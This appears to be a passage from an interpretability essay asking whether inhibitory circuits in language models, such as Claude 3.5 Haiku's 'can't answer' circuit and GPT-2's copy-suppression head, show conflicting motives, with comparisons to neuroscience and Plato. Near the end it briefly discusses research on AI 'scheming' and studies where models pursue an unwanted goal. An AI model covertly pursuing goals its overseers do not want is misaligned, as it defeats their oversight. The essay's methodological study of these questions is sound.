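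Further fine-tuning can weaken the effects of earlier fine-tuning. *SEAT* (2025) reports that after conventional fine-tuning on new facts, Llama3-8B-Instruct was less likely to respond that it couldn't answer when it lacked the information. This also happened with questions about entities that weren't in the new training data. It may be because training only on questions that have answers weakens the default "can't answer" response, but the study measures a broad shift in the model's activations and doesn't trace a circuit for that response.

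### Is refusal the default in other models?

The full circuit is best documented in Haiku, a 2024 model, and other models vary greatly in how often they decline. Galeone and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about a fake entity, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused about 40%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure entities, while a Qwen model refused 1.7%. If Qwen declines by default, that default must be much weaker or much easier to inhibit than Llama's.

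Some models seem closer to the opposite, with answering as the default and refusal as a late correction. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal from the highest logit among all other tokens, then calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer contributed to the difference.

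Support for answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the models later declined. Components that favoured declining tended to come later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. On average, the models still favoured an answer on 27% of unanswerable questions. When Nguyen and colleagues doubled or tripled the output of the components that favoured declining, the models gave fewer unsupported answers but also refused more questions they could have answered.

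This contradicts the account of Haiku less directly than it seems to. Many of the questions were unanswerable because they lacked information or because nobody knows the answer, rather than because they contained an unfamiliar name. The measure also counts only direct contributions to the logits. A "can't answer" feature in the middle layers could be active from the start but show up in the measure only when later layers used its output to change the logits. The Haiku graphs also contain features that push toward an answer, even for Batkin.

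Researchers now have tools to look for the circuit in other models. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups have built their own versions of the attribution-graph method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These reproduced many of the original findings, such as the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. But the behaviours in such small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and each graph still covers only one prompt. To show that "can't answer" is the default response, researchers would need to compare many graphs and show that the features for it are active across a wide range of conversations.

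They would also need to separate a lack of knowledge from other causes of refusal. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined true-or-false questions that offered "Unknown" as a third choice. Models often chose it even when the question was answerable, and instruction tuning made this more common. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often models chose the third option by at most 6.2 percentage points. Without a third option, models answered 52.5% to 83.4% of the affected questions correctly.

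## When inhibition is evidence of conflicting motives

Inhibition of one part of a model by another is weaker evidence of conflicting motives the more often it occurs without them. Researchers might infer a conflict because a person who begins to answer and then holds back often does have mixed motives.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows why. Write C for a conflict of motives and I for inhibition:

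P(C | I) = P(I | C) × P(C) / [P(I | C) × P(C) + P(I | not C) × P(not C)]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 behaviours, 100 involve a conflict. Inhibition appears in all 100 of these and in 95% of the other 900, which adds 855, so 955 behaviours show inhibition. Finding inhibition therefore raises the probability of conflict by only half a percentage point, from 10% to about 10.5% (100 of 955).

These percentages are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 95%. If inhibition appeared in 20% of the cases without conflict, finding it would raise the probability to 36%. If it appeared in 5% of them, the probability would be 69%.

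Nobody has measured the real rate, but several findings suggest that it is high. Suppression arose in a one-layer network that only chose between names. One search found suppression neurons in all ten of the GPT-2 and Pythia models it covered, and in five of seven model families each layer partly reverses the one before it. These are counts of models, neurons and layers, so they can't establish the 95% figure, which is a share of behaviours. Case studies can't establish it either. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and say that the limits of their tools undoubtedly biased which cases they selected.

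Inhibition is evidence of conflicting motives only if it is more common where motives conflict than where they don't. Rarity alone isn't enough. Only three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads stand out as negative, but the negative head L10H7 also suppresses copying in proverbs and recipes, where there are no conflicting motives.

A more specific pattern could be much better evidence, though it is hard to say what that pattern would be. If a pattern appeared in 60% of conflicts and 5% of other cases, finding it would raise the probability of a conflict from 10% to 57%.

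### Brains use inhibition too

The most serious objection to this reasoning is that brains also rely on inhibition. A frightened, hungry animal may well be torn between eating and fleeing, yet someone who examined its brain one synapse at a time would find cells exciting and inhibiting other cells, and nothing that looked like a motive.

The objection is correct by Bayes' rule. If every system consists of simple parts, whether or not it has conflicting motives, then finding simple parts doesn't change the probability of conflict. L10H7's simple function is therefore no evidence that the whole model lacks conflicting motives. It only removes one supposed reason for believing that the model has them.

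Nervous systems provide clear cases on both sides, including the stretch reflex. Two opposing sets of muscles move each joint, and *Modulation of Primary Afferent Nerve Fiber (Ia) Reciprocal Inhibition* explains how the spinal cord coordinates them. When a muscle stretches, a nerve fibre carries the signal to the spinal cord and splits in two. One branch excites the motor neuron that contracts the same muscle. The other excites an inhibitory neuron, which quiets the motor neuron of the opposing muscle. Without this inhibition, both muscles might contract and work against each other.

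*Spinal Control of Locomotion* credits Sir Charles Sherrington with first describing, in experiments on cats, how a muscle relaxes when the opposing muscle contracts. This inhibition keeps the two muscles from pulling against each other, so it is not a sign of conflict between them.

Inhibition in the retina helps the eye detect edges. Kramer and Davenport (2015), in *Lateral Inhibition in the Vertebrate Retina*, describe the basic observation: shining a small spot of light on the retina produces a response, but enlarging the spot can make the response smaller, because signals from the surrounding area inhibit the centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cell's output is the brightness it receives minus 80% of the average for its two neighbours:

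| | Dark | Dark | Dark, at the edge | Bright, at the edge | Bright | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The outputs are small in the uniform areas and differ most at the edge. *Retinal Lateral Inhibition Provides the Biological Basis of Long-Range Spatial Induction* describes this as efficient, because large uniform areas produce little activity and take fewer resources to represent. Current work on primates still uses the same principle, and *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* attributes much of the inhibition from the surround to horizontal cells, which connect neighbouring light receptors. This explanation doesn't require any cell to have darkness as its goal.

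Competition between actions is different because an animal may have two incentives that it can satisfy only by incompatible actions, so it has to choose. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* describes motivational systems as competing for expression. Hunger is one of the best-studied examples. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus signal a shortage of energy, and stimulating them makes an animal eat. According to *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa*, stimulation also makes animals perform actions they have learned will bring food, even when they have a competing drive. The stimulation is unpleasant if no food is available.

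Inhibition helps to settle the competition between hunger and fear. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* explains that a starving animal has to suppress fear and anxiety, or it would not take the risks that finding food requires. Both the inhibition and the rival motives are real, but the evidence for the motives comes from what hunger and fear make an animal do in different circumstances. The inhibition alone is not evidence of rival motives, because an inhibitory synapse between two groups of cells would look much the same in the spinal cord.

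### Plato's argument from conflict to parts

In Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues from inner conflict that the soul has parts. He assumes that the same thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. Apparent exceptions involve different parts or respects. A man who stands still while moving his hands is partly at rest and partly in motion. A spinning top stays in place with respect to its axis but moves with respect to its circumference.

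Socrates then considers people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. Something in the soul urges them to drink while something else forbids it. Since accepting and refusing are opposites, Plato concludes that two parts are at work, appetite and reason. He uses the story of Leontius to argue for a third part, spirit, which feels anger. Leontius was passing some corpses and wanted to look at them, but was disgusted at himself for wanting to. He covered his head for a while, then ran up to them and cursed his own eyes. His anger opposed his desire, so spirit must be distinct from appetite.

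In a well-known objection from 1966, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that someone can have two desires that can't both be satisfied, so it seems an undivided soul could want to drink and also want not to. Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, try to repair the argument by treating desires as dispositions to act. If someone who wants to drink will drink when given the chance, and someone who wants not to drink will refrain, then an undivided soul with both desires would have to do both, which is impossible. They recognise that this version is too simple, because a stronger desire can block a weaker one, and they develop a more complicated version to account for this.

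They also consider whether desires could be literal pushes and pulls. If so, the principle itself looks doubtful, because an undivided body can be pushed and pulled equally at the same time and stay where it is. A logit is similar, since opposite contributions to it add up to an ordinary number.

Timing is another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* points out that one soul could have opposing attitudes at different times, and that Thomas Hobbes explained mental conflict as rapid alternation between such attitudes. Opposed contributions to a logit do coexist within a single prediction. But a model that gives different answers to the same question on different attempts may simply be sampling from its probabilities, without conflicting motives on any attempt.

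It is also unclear where the division should stop. Appetite includes desires that conflict with each other, so the argument might divide it into further parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle can show where some division must exist, but not what the parts are like. To describe the parts, Plato relies on broader patterns in people's lives, such as whether they mainly pursue wisdom, honour or money. Brown's *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* emphasises that Plato still regards the soul as one thing as well as many.

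The inference about models also reverses Plato's argument. He infers separate parts from opposed motives, which his listeners know from their own lives, while interpretability researchers would have to infer motives from separate parts, which they can list by layer and number. Even if every conflict of motives required separate parts, it wouldn't follow that parts that oppose each other have motives.

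### What would count as evidence?

There is no settled test for conflicting motives in a neural network. The cases so far suggest four criteria:

- The opposed states concern outcomes, and not just which token comes next.
- Each state steers toward its end in varied situations and by varied means.
- The losing state persists and finds other routes.
- A single shared objective doesn't explain the opposition.

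Hunger and fear in an animal should pass a test for conflicting motives, and the stretch reflex should fail it. We can judge how reliable each criterion is by trying it on cases like these.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains why an active concept doesn't reveal a goal. A system could represent an earthquake because it has the information that one occurred or because an earthquake is its goal. To tell these apart, researchers need to know the system's propositional attitudes, such as belief or desire, and Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than attitudes. A feature's label can also mislead researchers about which concept is active. A feature they call "sycophancy" may be active when a model flatters someone, but a model can flatter without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering.

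Language models make this criterion harder to apply because they can affect outcomes only through tokens. One test is to change which tokens would produce the outcome, for example by changing the language or asking for a yes-or-no answer. If a state concerns the outcome, it should then favour the new tokens. This is still a low bar. Chalmers notes that even a thermostat plausibly has a certain temperature as its goal.

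**Varied means.** Philosophers often connect desire to flexible action. In Chalmers's rough statement of the principle, a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true, so its action should change when its information changes. A thermostat does worse here, since it has no other way to warm the room if the heater breaks. AgRP neurons pass, because stimulating them leads animals to perform whatever actions they have learned will produce food. The stretch reflex fails, because it always works through the same muscles. In Plato's case, appetite would pass if Bobonich is right to argue, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, that it can reason about means and ends.

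Inhibition in many different situations is not enough evidence of conflicting motives unless the means of inhibition also vary. The attention head L10H7 acts on many kinds of text, but it does the same thing in all of them, as a spelling checker does.

Leontius still wanted to look at the corpses after he covered his eyes, and he eventually gave in. In a transformer, persistence alone is weak evidence of a conflicting motive, because the residual stream automatically keeps whatever later layers don't cancel. Better evidence would be a state that fails to determine one token but then affects later text in a different way, perhaps through a caveat or a return to the rejected answer.

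A real conflict can also end without leaving such traces. If starvation suppresses an animal's fear thoroughly enough, the fear may stop affecting what the animal does. Finding that the losing state persists and affects behavior in other ways would therefore be useful evidence of a conflict, but failing to find this would be only weak evidence against one.

Copying heads raise the logit for "love" and L10H7 lowers it, and together they produce a better estimate of the next word. Their opposition can therefore be explained without assuming that they pursue different goals. But a shared origin does not rule out conflicting motives. Training on a single loss shapes every part of a pretrained model, just as natural selection shaped both hunger and fear, which can still conflict. Two states conflict if they now steer toward different goals.

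Conflict and inhibition can occur separately. If a heater set to 24 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 share a room, each with its own thermostat, they will work against each other all day, although neither sends the other any signal. That is a conflict, at least in a thin sense, without inhibition. If a single controller set to 21 degrees replaces both thermostats and switches the air conditioner off whenever it switches the heater on, there is inhibition but no conflict.

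The assumption that inhibition appears in every conflict therefore favored inferring conflict from inhibition. If inhibition appeared in 90% of conflicts and 95% of other cases, finding it would slightly lower the probability of conflict, from 10% to 9.5%.

### Applying the criteria

| | Outcomes | Varied means | Losing state persists | No shared objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | Not met: it steers attention away from a repeated name | Not met: it works by redirecting attention | No evidence | Not met: it helps find the right name |
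| Copy suppression | Not met: it lowers tokens that the model already predicts | Not met: many kinds of text, one kind of action | No evidence | Not met: it reduces average prediction error |
| Self-repair | Not met: it restores part of a logit | Partly met: backups and released suppression both contribute | Not met: the recovered support is for the original answer | Not met: ordinary correction and side effects explain much of it |
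| "Can't answer" circuit | Partly met: it affects whether the user gets an answer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear: one rule could explain it, but two kinds of training shaped it |

"Not met" here means that the known mechanism gives no support for the criterion. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 has no conflicting motives anywhere.

Of the first three, self-repair comes closest to showing conflicting motives, because an effect that an ablation removed returns by another route. If an animal found a new path to food after an obstacle blocked the old one, observers would take that as a sign of a goal. But much of the recovery happens because other heads suppress the answer less after the ablation, and the backup heads support the same name as the heads they replace, so there is no competing goal.

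The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the hardest case. Answering and declining differ in what they do for the user, and a model can phrase either in many ways. Pretraining rewards guessing and fine-tuning rewards admitting ignorance, so one could describe the result as a conflict between being helpful and avoiding falsehoods.

Haiku apologised when asked about Michael Batkin, but after the intervention on the Michael Jordan question it sometimes gave a single word such as "Hypothetical". This difference hints at varied means to the same end. A tendency to avoid unsupported answers might have adapted to the request for one word. But the features might simply raise the logits of many words connected with uncertainty, and the one-word format would then select one of them. The change also came from a strong intervention rather than from a conflict that arose by itself.

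A single rule explains most of the other findings: the model answers if the name is familiar and otherwise declines. A simple way to implement this rule is to decline by default and inhibit that default when the name is familiar. Haiku's false citation for Andrej Karpathy fits this explanation too, because a familiar name can inhibit the default even when the model doesn't know the answer. The explanation doesn't require a desire to please that overcame a desire to be accurate.

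To separate these explanations, researchers could push Haiku past its refusal for an unfamiliar name and study what it writes next. If the "can't answer" features only affect the choice of opening, the model should continue as if Batkin played chess. If they steer toward not misleading the user, the later text might include a correction, a warning or advice to check the claim, depending on the format. In that case, ablating the features should remove all of these. Researchers would also need to show the effects with the features at their normal activity levels, a test that the entity features in Gemma 2 2B did not clearly pass.

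Researchers have also reported competition between pathways that promote complying with a request and pathways that promote refusing it, and the same criteria apply to these findings.

### The dispute over mental language

Some interpretability researchers use the language of contests. Ortu and colleagues, for example, titled their study of facts and copied falsehoods *Competition of Mechanisms*. One could likewise say that Haiku's "can't answer" features outvote its sports features when it declines the question about Batkin. These words are accurate enough as descriptions of a sum, and they mislead only if a reader assumes that the losing side wanted to win. Lindsey and colleagues go further, writing of primitive "metacognitive" circuits that let Haiku know the extent of its own knowledge.

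Philosophers who are willing to ascribe desires to AI have a stronger case. Chalmers argues that people can hardly understand an AI system without knowing its goals and its model of the world, since these explain why it acts. He avoids the question of whether AI has a mind by proposing "generalized" attitudes, which play the role of beliefs and desires without requiring consciousness. He accepts that explanations in terms of algorithms will often predict a system's behaviour better, but argues that people can understand explanations in terms of goals, and that these capture patterns a list of operations would miss.

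*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger claim about language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. On some theories, having a desire means having the right dispositions, or being interpretable as having the desire. The paper concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires on all viable theories of these kinds. On other theories, such as those on which desire depends on pleasure, a system that can't have conscious experiences can't have desires.

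One obvious worry is that such theories would give desires to thermometers. *AI Wellbeing* reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply that interpreting a system as having beliefs and desires shows that it has them only if this explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. L10H7 doesn't meet this condition, because "it lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared" gives more precise predictions than "it dislikes repetition".

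A whole agent might meet these theories' criteria for desire even though a single attention head does not, which limits how far the philosophical case supports claims about circuits. If an agent had two conflicting desires, each might depend on thousands of components, many of them contributing to both. The theories don't imply that one inhibitory connection corresponds to one conflict between desires.

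*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) says that ascribing beliefs to AI is controversial and risks anthropomorphism. It nevertheless represents an AI's beliefs as a formal model of causes and effects, without claiming that the AI has a mind or is conscious. This approach is similar to Chalmers's compromise and lets researchers state and test claims while the philosophical question remains unsettled.

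The case for caution comes partly from the history of psychology. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim once produced a sequence of 16 signs, but it just repeated a request for an orange. The psychologist Herb Terrace found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also considered a simpler explanation for such sequences, that the animals had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted. Earlier researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had not ruled this out.

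Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms are hard to avoid and sometimes reasonable, but they object to using them without evidence for what the terms imply. Deception, for instance, requires a system to mislead someone while privately representing the truth, so researchers need evidence of both. By the same standard, a claim of conflicting motives needs evidence of two goals as well as evidence of opposition. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. An actor can also play someone who can't decide, so text in which a model describes itself as torn isn't sufficient evidence.

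Their most useful suggestion here is a control experiment. Many studies give a model two incompatible goals in a dramatic setting and report that it sometimes pursues the wrong one. Researchers could instead tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, the result would have the same form, but nobody would find it alarming. Comparing the two experiments would show how much of the interpretation comes from the dramatic setting.

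We can check claims about circuits in a similar way. In the account of Haiku, this means replacing the labels "can't answer" and "known answer" with "group 1" and "group 2". Dialogue activates group 1, familiar names activate group 2, and group 2 inhibits group 1. Changing either group can change the response. This description could fit a system with two motives or one with a single rule and an exception. To tell which, we would need evidence about what group 1 does after group 2 inhibits it.
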